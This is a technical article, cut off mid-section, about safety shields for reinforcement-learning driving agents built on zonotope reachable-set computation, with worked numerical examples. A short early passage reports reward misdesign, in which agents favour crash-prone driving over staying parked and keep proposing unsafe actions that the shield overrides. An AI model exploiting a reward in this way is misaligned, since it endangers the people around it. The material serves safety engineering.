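# Shielding reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles with zonotope reachable sets

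## What a shield does for a learning driver

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. Researchers use it to train programs that drive cars, so far mostly in simulation because the programs make mistakes while they learn. A shield is a separate component between such a program and the car that passes on only the actions it has verified as safe, both during learning and afterwards. Before the car acts, some shields compute a region that contains every position the car could reach and check whether it overlaps any place where the car must not be. They often store that region as a zonotope, a symmetric convex shape defined by a centre and a list of line segments, because a computer can quickly apply the equations of motion to such shapes.

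### A car deciding whether to change lane

A car in the right-hand lane of a motorway is closing on a slow lorry while a faster car comes up from behind in the left lane. The program driving the first car is the agent. The state is the position, speed and heading of all three vehicles at one moment. Several times a second the agent picks an action, which can be a decision such as "change to the left lane" or a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. The car and the traffic then move, and the agent receives the new state and a number called the reward.

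A policy is the rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. The total usually gives later rewards less weight, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯, where γ is between 0 and 1.

The agent does not know at first that pulling out in front of a faster car is dangerous. To learn what its actions lead to, it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not know. Exploitation means using the best action found so far. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) states that random exploration contradicts any guarantee of safety, which is why researchers still do most training for autonomous vehicles in simulators.

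### Why a collision penalty gives no guarantee

The usual way to discourage dangerous driving is to penalize it in the reward. The lane-changing agent in *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) receives a negative reward when its sideways and lengthwise distances to one of four surrounding vehicles are both small. Collision penalties are among the most common reward terms in research using the CARLA driving simulator, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

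During training, the agent learns from a penalty only after incurring it. A penalty for closeness lets it learn something before it crashes, but it still has to get close repeatedly to learn from the penalty. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes learning's dependence on collisions as "an insurmountable barrier to real-world deployment".

A crash penalty can look severe and still be too small to discourage unsafe driving. Suppose a parked car earns a reward of 0, a completed trip earns 1 and a crash earns −c. A policy that completes a share p of its trips and crashes on the rest earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which is better than staying parked when p/(1 − p) exceeds c. With c = 100, driving earns more than parking for any policy that completes more than 100 trips per crash, including policies that crash far too often to be licensed.

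*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of calculation to published reward functions. Nine of the ten papers it examined closely gave enough detail. In seven of the nine, a drive that ends in a crash halfway scores higher than never leaving the parking space. Even the strictest of the nine would favour driving over staying parked at 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17, which is itself a rough estimate. The survey is some years old and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, so these counts should not be taken to represent the field today. The same calculation still applies to any reward that trades collisions against progress.

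With a larger c, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that its best option is not to move, and it then stops gathering experience. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. That may well produce a better driver, but it doesn't provide a proof of safety, because the agent maximises an average and a very rare crash changes an average very little. After training, the agent can also meet traffic unlike any it met before, and Krasowski points out that reward-based methods guarantee nothing in such states.

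In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) trained agents with five standard algorithms to balance a simulated pendulum and stabilise a simulated drone. The unshielded agents kept violating the safety limits even after their learning had levelled off.

### The idea of a shield

In 2015, Bloem and colleagues proposed adding a component to a finished system to enforce safety properties while the system runs, and called it a shield. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues extended the idea to learning agents in 2018, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their shield must satisfy correctness, which means that no sequence of actions the shield allows violates the safety specification, and minimum interference, which means that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safety.

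Building a shield requires a precise statement of what must never happen and a coarse model of how the surroundings can respond to each action. The model must include everything that can happen, but it need not predict what will. It lets the shield plan ahead, which a simple alarm cannot do. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff. The shield has to slow the car long before the edge, because past a certain point braking no longer helps. On the motorway, the corresponding point is the moment after which neither the agent nor the driver behind can avoid the collision.

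In one test, a simulated car had to learn to circle a block without hitting the walls. Without a shield, its reward rose during training, but it was still crashing at the end. With a shield, it never crashed, and it learned faster. The problem was small: a square of 480 by 480 pixels, with walls as the only hazard and a shield that took two seconds to compute. The test therefore shows that the idea can work, but gives little evidence of how it would perform in traffic.

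The shield has to stay on after training. Designers can penalize the agent for each proposal that the shield corrects, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that this does not keep unsafe actions out of the final policy. If the agent instead receives the ordinary reward for the corrected action, nothing discourages it from proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones.

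### Checking a region instead of a single path

The 2018 shields check a finite list of states. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so no list can include every combination, and a motorway shield instead checks whole regions of states at once.

The reachable set contains all states the car can be in at a given time, for all allowed starting states, inputs and disturbances such as gusts of wind. Computing it exactly is usually too hard, so the shield computes an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true one but may be larger. The unsafe set is the region the car must not enter, such as the space a lorry may occupy.

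The true reachable set R lies inside its over-approximation R̂. If R̂ does not overlap the unsafe set U, neither does R, so the car cannot reach U. But an overlap between R̂ and U does not mean the car can reach U, because the overlap may lie entirely in the part of R̂ outside R.

Suppose that one second from now the car's front bumper can be between 29.5 and 30.5 metres ahead of where it is, and the shield has computed a range of 29 to 31 metres. If the rear of the lorry cannot be nearer than 32 metres, the shield has proved that there will be no contact at that moment. If it could be as near as 30.8 metres, the computed interval overlaps the unsafe set and the shield rejects the action, although the bumper would have stayed at least 30 centimetres short. Rejecting safe actions in this way is called conservatism, and it is the method's drawback. In the terms of Krasowski and colleagues,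 the provably safe actions are a subset of the safe ones, so the check never accepts an unsafe action.

A lane change could avoid a collision for one second but leave the car with no way to avoid one in the next. The shield therefore verifies each action together with a continuation that ends in a state where the car can safely remain, such as a standstill. By induction, if the car starts in a state with a verified way out, and every action the shield allows leads only to such states, then the car always has a way out. This guarantee does not hold if the shield is switched on too late for the car to have a verified way out, such as half a second before a crash.

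### One pass through the control loop

Checking a driving policy online, one step at a time, requires considering only the current traffic situation. In principle, an engineer could instead verify the finished policy once, before the car leaves the factory. Krasowski explains that this rarely works for driving, because the verification would have to cover every traffic situation that could occur and be repeated after each change to the policy.

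1. The sensors deliver the current state, with a bound on how wrong the measurement can be.
2. The agent proposes to move into the left lane.
3. The shield computes the reachable set for the start of that lane change followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre, usually braking to a stop. For the same stretch of time it computes all the space that the lorry and the faster car could occupy.
4. If the car's set stays clear of that space throughout, the car begins the lane change, and the shield stores the braking manoeuvre it has just verified.
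5. If the sets overlap, the shield looks for a different action that passes the test. When it finds none in time, the car carries out the braking manoeuvre stored in the previous step.
6. The agent receives the reward and the new state, and the loop starts again.

The shield does not need to find a new safe action at every step. If a search fails, the car can follow the stored manoeuvre, which the shield has already verified.

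The shield can arrive at a different action in step 5 in several ways, which Krasowski and colleagues sort into three kinds. Action replacement swaps the unsafe proposal for a verified action, such as a random safe one or the fail-safe manoeuvre. Action projection changes the unsafe proposal to the nearest verified action, perhaps the same manoeuvre with a little less acceleration. Action masking lets the agent choose only from verified actions, so it cannot propose an unsafe one.

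With masking, the shield must act before the agent chooses. The longer 2017 preprint by Alshiekh and colleagues describes both this arrangement, where the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, and one where the shield corrects the agent's choice afterward. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), placing the shield after the agent is generally easier to implement, but careless integration can slow exploration and make it harder for the agent to link actions to their rewards.

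### What the guarantee rests on

A proof about a car applies only to a model of the car and its surroundings. This is especially clear in the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, who compute the shield by solving a game between the agent's side and the environment. If the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won for the agent's side, so the theorem remains true even if the car has crashed.

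For shields that compute reachable sets, the guarantee needs all of the following to hold at once.

| Assumption | What it means for the lane change | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle model | The equations of motion, with their error margins, cover everything the real car can do | A heavy load makes the car respond outside the margins |
| Disturbance bounds | Wind, slope and grip stay within stated limits | The left lane has a patch of ice |
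| Perception | The sensors detect every relevant object and measure it to within a stated error | A motorcycle behind the faster car goes undetected |
| Limits on other road users | The other drivers brake, accelerate and steer no harder than the shield assumes | The faster car swerves across two lanes |
| Computing time | The shield finishes its check, or has a verified fallback ready, before the car must act | Dense traffic makes the check overrun and no fallback is in store |

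Of these assumptions, the model of the car itself is the easiest to satisfy. Krasowski notes that engineers often already have such a model, or can estimate one from recorded drives so that it covers the observed behaviour. A simplified model is enough if its error margins cover the real car's behaviour. Other road users are harder to model because their next moves are unknown. If the shield accounts for everything they could physically do, it will reject almost every lane change as unsafe. If it assumes instead that they drive politely, the safety proof no longer holds once a driver does not.

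In practice, researchers often weaken the goal to what Krasowski and colleagues call legal or passive safety, which does not count an unavoidable collision caused by someone else as a violation. For example, a car that brakes to a standstill behind a lorry and is then hit by a driver looking at a phone still meets its specification.

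## Computing where the car can go

A car's reachable set grows and changes shape over time, and a shield has to recompute it several times a second. Zonotopes suit this job because the computation consists mostly of two operations, both of which a computer can perform on zonotopes quickly and exactly.

### A centre and a list of generators

A zonotope in n dimensions is the set of all points c + β₁g₁ + ⋯ + βₚgₚ, where the vector c is the centre, the vectors g₁, …, gₚ are the generators, and each factor βᵢ can take any value from −1 to 1. In matrix form, this set is {c + Gβ, |βᵢ| ≤ 1}, where the columns of G are the generators and β is the vector of factors.

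In the plane, one generator gives a line segment, two give a parallelogram, and a third in a new direction makes a hexagon. The shape is always convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. It is also symmetric about its centre, because reversing the sign of every factor reflects a point through the centre.

To multiply every point of a zonotope by a matrix M, a computer only has to multiply the centre and the generators, since

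M(c + Gβ) = Mc + (MG)β.

The factors are the same on both sides and have the same limits, so the result is again a zonotope and contains exactly the right points. This operation is called a linear map.

The Minkowski sum, written ⊕, collects every sum of a point from one set and a point from another. For two zonotopes, the centres add up and the lists of generators go end to end:

(c₁, G₁) ⊕ (c₂, G₂) = (c₁ + c₂, [G₁ G₂]).

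This is exact too, because the two points vary independently and the combined list keeps a separate factor for every generator.

Both operations are fast because they use the shape's generators instead of its corners. A box in 20 dimensions has over a million corners but only 20 generators. For a fixed number of generators per dimension, the computation needed for a linear map grows with the cube of the dimension, while that for a sum grows linearly, according to Althoff and Krogh (2011) in *Zonotope Bundles for the Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets*.

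Checking whether a zonotope crosses a flat boundary is just as easy. For any direction ℓ, the largest value of ℓ·x over the zonotope is ℓ·c + |ℓ·g₁| + ⋯ + |ℓ·gₚ|, because each factor can be −1 or 1, whichever makes its term larger.

### One step forward in time

Over a short time step, a simple model of a vehicle has the form

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k).

Here x is the state, u is the agent's action, and w is the disturbance. The matrix A describes how the next state depends on the current one, and B describes how it depends on the action.

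Suppose the state could be anywhere in R(k), the action anywhere in U and the disturbance anywhere in W. Then A x(k) can be any point of A R(k), and B u(k) any point of B U. Any of these can occur together with any other and with any disturbance, so the new state can be any sum of the three, which gives

R(k+1) = A R(k) ⊕ B U ⊕ W.

If R(k), U and W are zonotopes, so is R(k+1), and the computer can repeat the step any number of times. Later papers commonly credit this use of zonotopes to Girard (2005), in *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes*. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) built the formula into a shield for a small drone learning to fly through a narrowing canyon in their laboratory. They start from a tiny zonotope around the drone's current state and test a proposed action by shrinking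 U to that action alone.

The result covers the real vehicle only if the assumptions about perception, the vehicle model and the disturbances hold. Engineers can estimate the size of W from recorded drives.

### One second at 20 m/s

A car's measured speed is 20 m/s, with an error of up to 0.5 m/s. The state consists of the front bumper's position in metres and the car's speed. The agent chooses an acceleration of 2α m/s², with α between −1 and 1, and wind and slope together cause a further acceleration of up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction. Both accelerations stay constant during each 0.5 s step.

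In one step, the position grows by 0.5 times the speed. An acceleration a adds another 0.125a to the position and 0.5a to the speed. At each step, the action therefore adds the generator (0.25, 1) and the disturbance adds (0.025, 0.1). The start set has its centre at (0, 20) and a single generator, (0, 0.5), for the speed error.

The centre moves to (10, 20) after one step and to (20, 20) after two. The generators develop as follows.

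| Where the uncertainty comes from | Generator after 0.5 s | Generator after 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Measured speed | (0.25, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| First action | (0.25, 1) | (0.75, 1) |
| First disturbance | (0.025, 0.1) | (0.075, 0.1) |
| Second action | – | (0.25, 1) |
| Second disturbance | – | (0.025, 0.1) |

The first entries in the last column add up to 1.6, so after 1 s the bumper is between 18.4 and 21.6 m from where it started. The second entries add up to 2.7, so the speed is between 17.3 and 22.7 m/s.

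The zonotope also records how position and speed are related. The bumper is at 18.4 m only if every factor is −1, and in that case the speed is 17.3 m/s. A shield that stored only the two ranges would have to allow for the impossible combination of a car at 18.4 m doing 22.7 m/s.

### Picking out one action

The range from 18.4 to 21.6 m covers every action the agent might take. To check one action, the shield fixes the factors that represent it, a step researchers call slicing. Fixing the factor of generator g at the value b moves the centre by bg and removes g from the list of generators. The shield can therefore compute one set in advance for all actions and then test each action with a few additions.

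If the agent brakes with α = −1 in both steps, the centre moves back by 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 m, to 19 m. The remaining generators, for the speed error and the two disturbances, add up to 0.6 m, so the slice runs from 18.4 to 19.6 m. Those generators have to stay because the agent can't control the wind or the speedometer.

Now suppose another car may occupy the road from 20.5 m onwards at that moment. The full set reaches 21.6 m, so a check without slicing would fail. With a constant α, the bumper is at 20 + α metres, give or take 0.6 m. It stays out of the other car's space if 20.6 + α is at most 20.5, so α must be at most −0.1, which is an acceleration of at most −0.2 m/s². (At exactly −0.1 the two regions just touch, so a strict shield would require slightly more braking.) Almost half of the agent's options pass this check.

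Holding α constant takes some care because the Minkowski sum introduces a new factor at every step, even when the action stays the same. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) solve this in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* by adding the action to the state as an entry that never changes. In the example, the state becomes position, speed and chosen acceleration, and the start set gets the generator (0, 0, 2). After two steps, this generator becomes (1, 2, 2), still with the single factor α. Keeping each factor tied to its action later lets their shield derive limits on the action directly from the reachable set.

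### Between the time steps

The sets so far describe the car only at 0.5 s and 1 s, and it covers about 10 m between those instants. A pedestrian may be standing 12 m ahead, for example. After 0.5 s, the front bumper has travelled less than 10.6 m, so the car has not reached the pedestrian. After 1 s, the rear bumper of a 4.5 m long car is at least 13.9 m along, so the car has already driven through the pedestrian's position. Neither set touches the pedestrian, so checking only these two sets would miss the collision.

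A shield therefore needs sets that cover whole intervals of time. Many researchers compute them with CORA, the Continuous Reachability Analyzer, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich. The *Manual* for its 2026 version, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, describes the method for linear systems. CORA computes where the start set will be at the end of the time step, encloses both sets and the straight lines between them, and then enlarges the result because real trajectories curve.

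The enclosing step uses the line between each point x and the point Lx that it moves to in one time step. Every point on this line has the form ½(I + L)x + λ·½(I − L)x, where I is the identity matrix and λ lies between −1 and 1. Substituting x = c + Gβ produces products λβᵢ. Each product also lies between −1 and 1, so replacing it with a new factor gives a zonotope. This zonotope is slightly too large because the new factors can vary independently and the products cannot. For the first half-second of the example, without any acceleration, the formula gives a range from −0.25 to 10.25 m, while the true range starts at 0.

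Curvature adds little here, because with an acceleration of at most 2.2 m/s², the car strays from the straight line between its start and end positions by at most 2.2 × 0.5² / 8, or about 7 cm, in a 0.5 s step. Halving the step would reduce this to a quarter but double the number of steps to compute.

### When the equations are not linear

So far the car has driven straight ahead. Once it steers, its forward speed is v cos ψ, where ψ is its heading relative to the road. This term is nonlinear in ψ, so a matrix can't express it. The usual remedy is to linearize the equations around a chosen point and bound the error. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2008), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*, bound it with Lagrange remainders, a standard formula for the error of a truncated Taylor series. They add the bound to the linear model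 as another uncertain input, so the set computed for that model contains the reachable set of the original equations.

For a car going almost straight at 20 m/s, the linear approximation of v cos ψ is v. If the heading varies by up to 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, the approximation is wrong by at most 0.025 m/s. At 0.3 radians, the error can reach 0.9 m/s. Making the heading range six times as wide makes the error about 36 times as large, so nonlinear methods work well only on small sets.

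The error depends on how far the reachable set extends, which in turn depends on the error, so CORA starts by guessing an error bound. It computes the reachable set with this guess, then calculates how large the error can become anywhere in that set. If the calculated error fits within the guess, the guess was valid, and CORA repeats the computation with the smaller value. Otherwise, it enlarges the guess and tries again. After several failures, it splits the set into smaller pieces and handles them separately.

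Althoff and colleagues warn that poorly chosen settings, such as the length of the time step, can make the computed set uselessly large even when better settings would give a reasonable one. The toolbox has algorithms that choose the settings automatically for linear and nonlinear systems.

### Too many generators

Each step in the example added two generators, so a shield that looked 5 s ahead in steps of 0.1 s would end up with 101 generators for a two-dimensional set. A zonotope's order is the ratio of its generators to its dimensions. Order reduction replaces a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators.

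The most common reduction method, which Girard introduced, keeps some generators and puts a box around the rest. Half the box's length in each dimension is the sum of the absolute values of the boxed generators' components in that dimension. For example, if we keep (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 1) from the five generators after 1 s, boxing replaces the other three with (0.35, 0) and (0, 1.2). The position still ranges from 18.4 to 21.6 m, but the boxed part no longer links higher speed to a position further ahead. The second action also loses its own generator, so the shield can no longer slice for it. A shield that relies on slicing therefore has to exempt the action's generators from the reduction.

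Absorption instead selects as many generators as there are dimensions and lengthens them until they cover the unwanted ones. The resulting uncertainty depends heavily on which generators are selected. If the computer selects (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 1), it must absorb (0.25, 1). Because the selected pair point in similar directions, the third generator equals −4 times the first plus 3 times the second. The first must therefore become five times as long and the second four times, and the uncertainty in position grows from 1.6 to 5.6 m. If the computer absorbs (0.75, 1) into the other two instead, the uncertainty stays at 1.6 m.

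When a shield reduces the set after every step, the errors can compound, which is known as the wrapping effect. For example, if a square turns by 45 degrees at each step and is then replaced by the upright box around it, the sides grow by a factor of √2 each time. After eight steps, the true square is back where it began, but the computed one has sides 16 times as long.

Althoff and Krogh avoid this for linear systems by moving the start set and the effect of the inputs forward separately. They box only the contribution from each new step and add the box to a running total. They never multiply a box by the matrix again, so its error cannot grow. This method does not work for nonlinear equations, because they do not allow the start set and the inputs to be treated separately.

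In nonlinear problems, the choice of reduction method therefore still matters. In *RAZeR*, Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026) estimate whether boxing or absorbing each surplus generator will add more error after the next step's matrix is applied. For a generator g and a matrix M, ‖|M||g|‖₁ − ‖Mg‖₁ measures how much wider the ranges become after the step because g was boxed before it. The inner bars take the absolute value of each entry, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute values of the entries. In the car example, the difference is zero because the matrix and the generators have no negative entries, so boxing would not widen the ranges of position and speed half a second later.

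Krsmanović and colleagues tested their method on eleven nonlinear scenarios with four limits on the zonotope order. In almost all of them, it produced substantially smaller sets than the best of four standard methods and took about 10 per cent more computing time on average. It did worse on two groups of benchmarks, which they attribute to poor predictions of the next matrix. Some runs with the standard methods failed because the sets grew uncontrollably.

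### Boxes, ellipsoids and polytopes

The simplest alternative shape for storing the reachable set is a box, which has one range for each number in the state. But rotating or shearing a box gives a shape that is no longer a box. The computation then has to enclose the result of every linear map in a new box, which brings the wrapping effect back at each step.

An ellipsoid remains an ellipsoid under a linear map, and its description stays the same size. But the Minkowski sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid. Adding a line segment to a circle, for example, gives the outline of a running track. Each time step adds a disturbance, and enclosing the resulting sum in a new ellipsoid adds some over-approximation.

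A polytope is a bounded convex shape with flat faces, such as a box or a zonotope. Polytopes can be exact where zonotopes are not, but their descriptions become very large. A zonotope with 30 generators in six dimensions takes 186 numbers to store, but a list of its faces could have 285,012 entries by Althoff and Krogh's formula.

| Shape | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
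| Box | Over-approximation | Exact | Exact |
| Ellipsoid | Exact | Over-approximation | Over-approximation |
| Polytope | Exact | Exact but slow | Exact |
| Zonotope | Exact | Exact | Over-approximation |

Althoff and Krogh timed polytopes and zonotopes on randomly generated linear systems. With polytopes, one time step took on average 0.025 s in two dimensions, 1 s in three and 15 s in four, and in four dimensions the computation often failed to finish. With zonotopes, a step took about 0.001 s in two, three and four dimensions, and 5 s in 1,000. The computer dates from around 2011, so the times would be shorter now, but faster hardware does not change how steeply the computing time for polytopes rises with dimension. The zonotopes were only slightly larger than the polytopes.

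### Cutting a corner off a square

The table's one gap for zonotopes is intersection. Suppose one sensor places a vehicle in a square where both coordinates are between −1 and 1. Another places it in a long tilted rectangle that covers the square except for the corner where the coordinates add up to more than 1. The vehicle must be in the overlap, which is a pentagon. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centers, so a flat one has an even number of sides and cannot be a pentagon. A shield that stores plain zonotopes therefore has to enclose the pentagon in a symmetric shape. If it uses the original square, it loses the information from the second sensor.

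A constrained zonotope can describe the pentagon exactly. It has a centre and generators like any zonotope, but its factors must also satisfy linear equations Aβ = b (this A is unrelated to the matrix that moves the state forward). Here, two factors β₁ and β₂ give the two coordinates. A third factor, β₃, has a generator of length zero, so it affects the set only through the equation β₁ + β₂ − 1.5β₃ = −0.5. Since β₃ is between −1 and 1, the equation keeps β₁ + β₂ between −2 and 1, which cuts off the corner. Constrained zonotopes can represent any polytope, and their linear maps, Minkowski sums and intersections are all exact. However, finding how far a constrained zonotope extends in a given direction requires solving an optimisation problem, whereas a plain zonotope requires only a sum.

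Althoff and Krogh addressed this with the zonotope bundle, which stores the square and the rectangle in a list without computing their intersection, and applies each operation to every zonotope in the list. This can overestimate a Minkowski sum: the ranges from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 do not overlap, but after adding the range from −1 to 1 to each, they overlap between −0.5 and 0.5.

A bundle avoids an obstacle if at least one of its zonotopes does. Althoff and Krogh also state the converse, that a bundle hits an obstacle whenever all its zonotopes do, but this is false in two or more dimensions. For example, three line segments that form a triangle meet in pairs but have no point in common. If two of them are the bundle's zonotopes and the third is the obstacle, both zonotopes hit the obstacle but the bundle does not. The mistake doesn't make the test unsafe, because it only causes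 the test to report an overlap where there is none.

They tested the idea on an emergency manoeuvre. A car approaches a crossing at about 20 m/s with a stationary vehicle in its lane, too close for braking to be the better option, so it swerves around the vehicle and then brakes. The model has six state variables, and some of its equations divide by the speed, so the linearisation error grows as the car slows down. To keep the error small, the program has to split the reachable set repeatedly. Each split intersects the set with two halves of the space, which makes plain zonotopes less accurate, so they soon need splitting again.

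With plain zonotopes, the number of pieces grew rapidly and the verification failed. It also failed with polytopes, because Minkowski sums in six dimensions were infeasible to compute. Only bundles made it possible to verify that the car would miss the stationary vehicle and stay out of the neighbouring lane. Computing the first 3.6 s of driving took 33 s with bundles and 116 s with plain zonotopes, so neither was close to fast enough at the time for use in a moving car.

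### Sets that bend

Zonotopes, bundles and constrained zonotopes are all convex, but the set of places a turning car can reach often isn't. For example, suppose a car travels at 10 m/s for 2 s, turning at a constant rate that changes its heading by at most 1 radian in either direction. It ends up 20 m ahead if it goes straight, and 16.8 m ahead and 9.2 m to one side if it turns as hard as it can. The possible end points form an arc. Any convex set that contains both ends of the arc also contains the point 16.8 m straight ahead, where the car cannot be after 2 s.

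Slicing a plain zonotope does not remove the problem. The forward distance varies with α², but a plain zonotope only allows factors to the first power, so it must represent the whole variation from 16.8 to 20 m as uncertainty. A slice for driving straight ahead therefore still contains more than 3 m of road, even though the agent's choice completely determines the end point.

Polynomial zonotopes allow powers and products of factors. The end point of the turn is then

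(20, 0) + (0, 10)α + (−3.33, 0)α² + (0, −0.83)α³,

with an error of at most 0.17 m forwards and 0.03 m sideways. The error gets generators of its own, with independent factors that the agent cannot influence. For driving straight ahead, the slice now runs from about 19.8 to 20.2 m.

Kochdumper and colleagues represent all the reachable sets in their shield this way. In one of their examples, the agent's two inputs multiply each other in the equations of motion, and the reachable set has a term in α₁α₂. They obtain such sets by approximating the equations of motion with polynomials instead of linear functions and bounding the remaining error as before. The CORA manual recommends the same combination for strongly nonlinear systems.

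Polynomial zonotopes are not closed under intersection either. Constrained polynomial zonotopes, which add polynomial equations between the factors, are closed under unions and all the operations in the table. Both kinds make it harder to check whether a reachable set overlaps an obstacle. CORA can test exactly whether two plain zonotopes overlap, but its tests for sets with polynomial terms are approximate and err towards reporting an overlap, which makes the shield more conservative.

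## Setting the limits for the car and the traffic

A reachable set contains every possible position only if the limits used to compute it hold. For the shielded car, these limits are the equations of motion, a set of disturbances W and a set of measurement errors V. For other road users, they are assumptions about how hard people brake, accelerate and steer. If any of these limits is too tight, the computation still runs, but the real vehicle can leave the resulting set.

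### Two models of a car

The kinematic single-track model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, like a bicycle. It assumes that each wheel moves exactly in the direction it points. For a car with speed v, steering angle δ and a distance L between its axles, the heading ψ then changes at the rate

ψ̇ = (v/L) tan δ,

and the position changes at v cos ψ forwards and v sin ψ sideways. Kochdumper and colleagues use versions of this model for simulated traffic and for an F1tenth racecar, a model car about half a metre long. For the racecar, the second input sets the turning rate directly, although the paper calls it a steering angle. The racecar model also includes the speed controller, because the car takes time to reach the speed the agent asks for.

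A tyre produces a sideways force only when it moves at a small angle to the direction it points, called the slip angle. A model with tyre slip adds the sideways speed and the turning rate to the state, and calculates the force on each axle from its slip angle. For small angles, the force is roughly proportional to the angle. In a steady bend, the turning radius is then (L + Kv²)/δ, where K depends on the tyres and the car's weight distribution. The kinematic model, which ignores slip, gives about L/δ.

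With L = 2.7 m, K = 0.0025 s²/m and a steering angle of 0.03 radians (just under 2 degrees), the kinematic model gives a turning radius of 90 m at 5 m/s and the slip model gives 92 m, so slip hardly matters. At 20 m/s, the radii are 90 and 123 m. Over the next 20 m of road, the kinematic model moves the car 2.2 m sideways and the slip model only 1.6 m. A shield that used the kinematic model without a margin could approve a swerve that does not clear the obstacle. With twice the steering angle at 20 m/s, the kinematic model predicts a sideways acceleration of 8.9 m/s², which is about the limit on dry asphalt and impossible on a wet road.

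The slip model divides by the forward speed to compute slip angles, so its equations break down as the car comes to a stop, which is how most fail-safe manoeuvres end. Its proportional force law also fails close to the limit of grip, and it needs values for mass, tyre stiffness and friction, which change with the load and the weather. A shield can keep the simpler model at higher speeds if it caps the car's total acceleration and makes W large enough to cover the slip.

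### Fitting the error bounds to recorded drives

Engineers can find W and V from data by conformance checking. They drive the car and record its inputs and measurements. For each recording, they compute the reachable set that the model predicts from the same start with the same inputs. The model conforms to the recordings if every measurement lies in R(k) ⊕ V, the reachable set at the time of the measurement, enlarged by the measurement error. If a measurement falls outside, they widen W or V until it fits. They look for the smallest W and V for which the model conforms, because larger sets make the shield reject more safe actions.

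One recording often has two possible explanations. If the model predicts that a car covers 1.00 m in 2 s and the sensors report 1.04 m, the extra 4 cm could be a position error, which belongs in V, or the effect of an unmodelled acceleration of 0.02 m/s², which belongs in W. After 4 s, the position error would still be 4 cm, but the acceleration would have moved the car an extra 16 cm, so longer recordings help to separate the two.

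For the racecar, Kochdumper and colleagues obtained a W that allows an extra acceleration between −0.007 and 0.0035 m/s² and an extra turning rate between −0.0104 and 0.0132 rad/s. The main measurement errors in V are as follows.

| Measured quantity | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| Position along x | −5.8 cm | 4.5 cm |
| Position along y | −4.4 cm | 4.7 cm |
| Speed | −0.093 m/s | 0.056 m/s |
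| Heading | −2.6° | 3.4° |

The paper gives these ranges in units of rates, such as metres per second for a position, which is evidently a mistake. The ranges are not symmetric about zero, but a zonotope can represent them exactly because its centre can be anywhere.

The racecar's shield predicts 2 s ahead, during which the car travels 1 m at its top speed of 0.5 m/s. The heading error can shift the end point sideways by 5.9 cm, and the position error can add another 4.7 cm. The turning disturbance adds only 1.3 cm. Most of the sideways uncertainty comes from errors in locating the car, so a better position estimate would shrink the reachable set far more than a model with tyre slip would.

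Conformance checking covers only the behaviour in the recordings. Sets fitted to a slow car on a clean floor may be too small for a faster car or a slippery floor. Tracking error bounds obtained by sampling simulated drives have the same weakness.

### From a point to a car body

The reachable set describes a reference point, usually the centre of the car, but collisions involve the whole body. If the centre is at (pₓ, p_y), a point on the body that lies d₁ ahead of the centre and d₂ to its left is at

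x = pₓ + d₁ cos ψ − d₂ sin ψ,
y = p_y + d₁ sin ψ + d₂ cos ψ.

For a car of length l and width w, d₁ ranges from −l/2 to l/2 and d₂ from −w/2 to w/2. The occupancy set contains all these points for every position and heading in the reachable set.

Kochdumper and colleagues simulate a BMW 320i, which is 4.51 m long and 1.61 m wide. If the car points exactly along the road, its body extends 0.81 m to each side of its centre. If its heading is uncertain by 0.05 radians, a corner can be 0.92 m to one side of the centre, so the shield has to keep another 11 cm clear on each side.

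The agent can choose its action, but every part of the body has to stay clear of the obstacle. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore remove the body's factors from the safety conditions before they look for a safe action. In one of their examples, α₁ and α₂ stand for the action, and the condition

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₁²α₃ ≤ 1.5

has to hold for every α₃ between −1 and 1. The worst case is α₃ = 1, which leaves α₁² + α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, which would let unsafe actions through.) A simpler method replaces the product α₁²α₃ with a new independent factor. That is also safe, but it gives the stricter condition α₁ + α₂ ≤ −0.5. With α₁ = 0, the first method allows α₂ up to 0.5 and the second only up to −0.5.

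### What other road users may do

A shield has no access to another driver's intentions, so it uses set-based prediction to compute all the space that driver's vehicle could occupy under stated limits. The best-known tool for this is Koschi and Althoff's *SPOT* (Set-Based Prediction Of Traffic Participants), which was built for road vehicles.

The tool first bounds a vehicle's motion using only physics. If a vehicle at position p has velocity v and can accelerate by at most a in any direction, then after a time t its centre lies within a circle of radius ½at² around p + vt. With a = 8 m/s², the radius is 1 m after half a second, 4 m after one second and 16 m after two. A circle 32 m across covers every lane of a motorway, so this bound alone would soon leave no space that the shielded car could safely enter.

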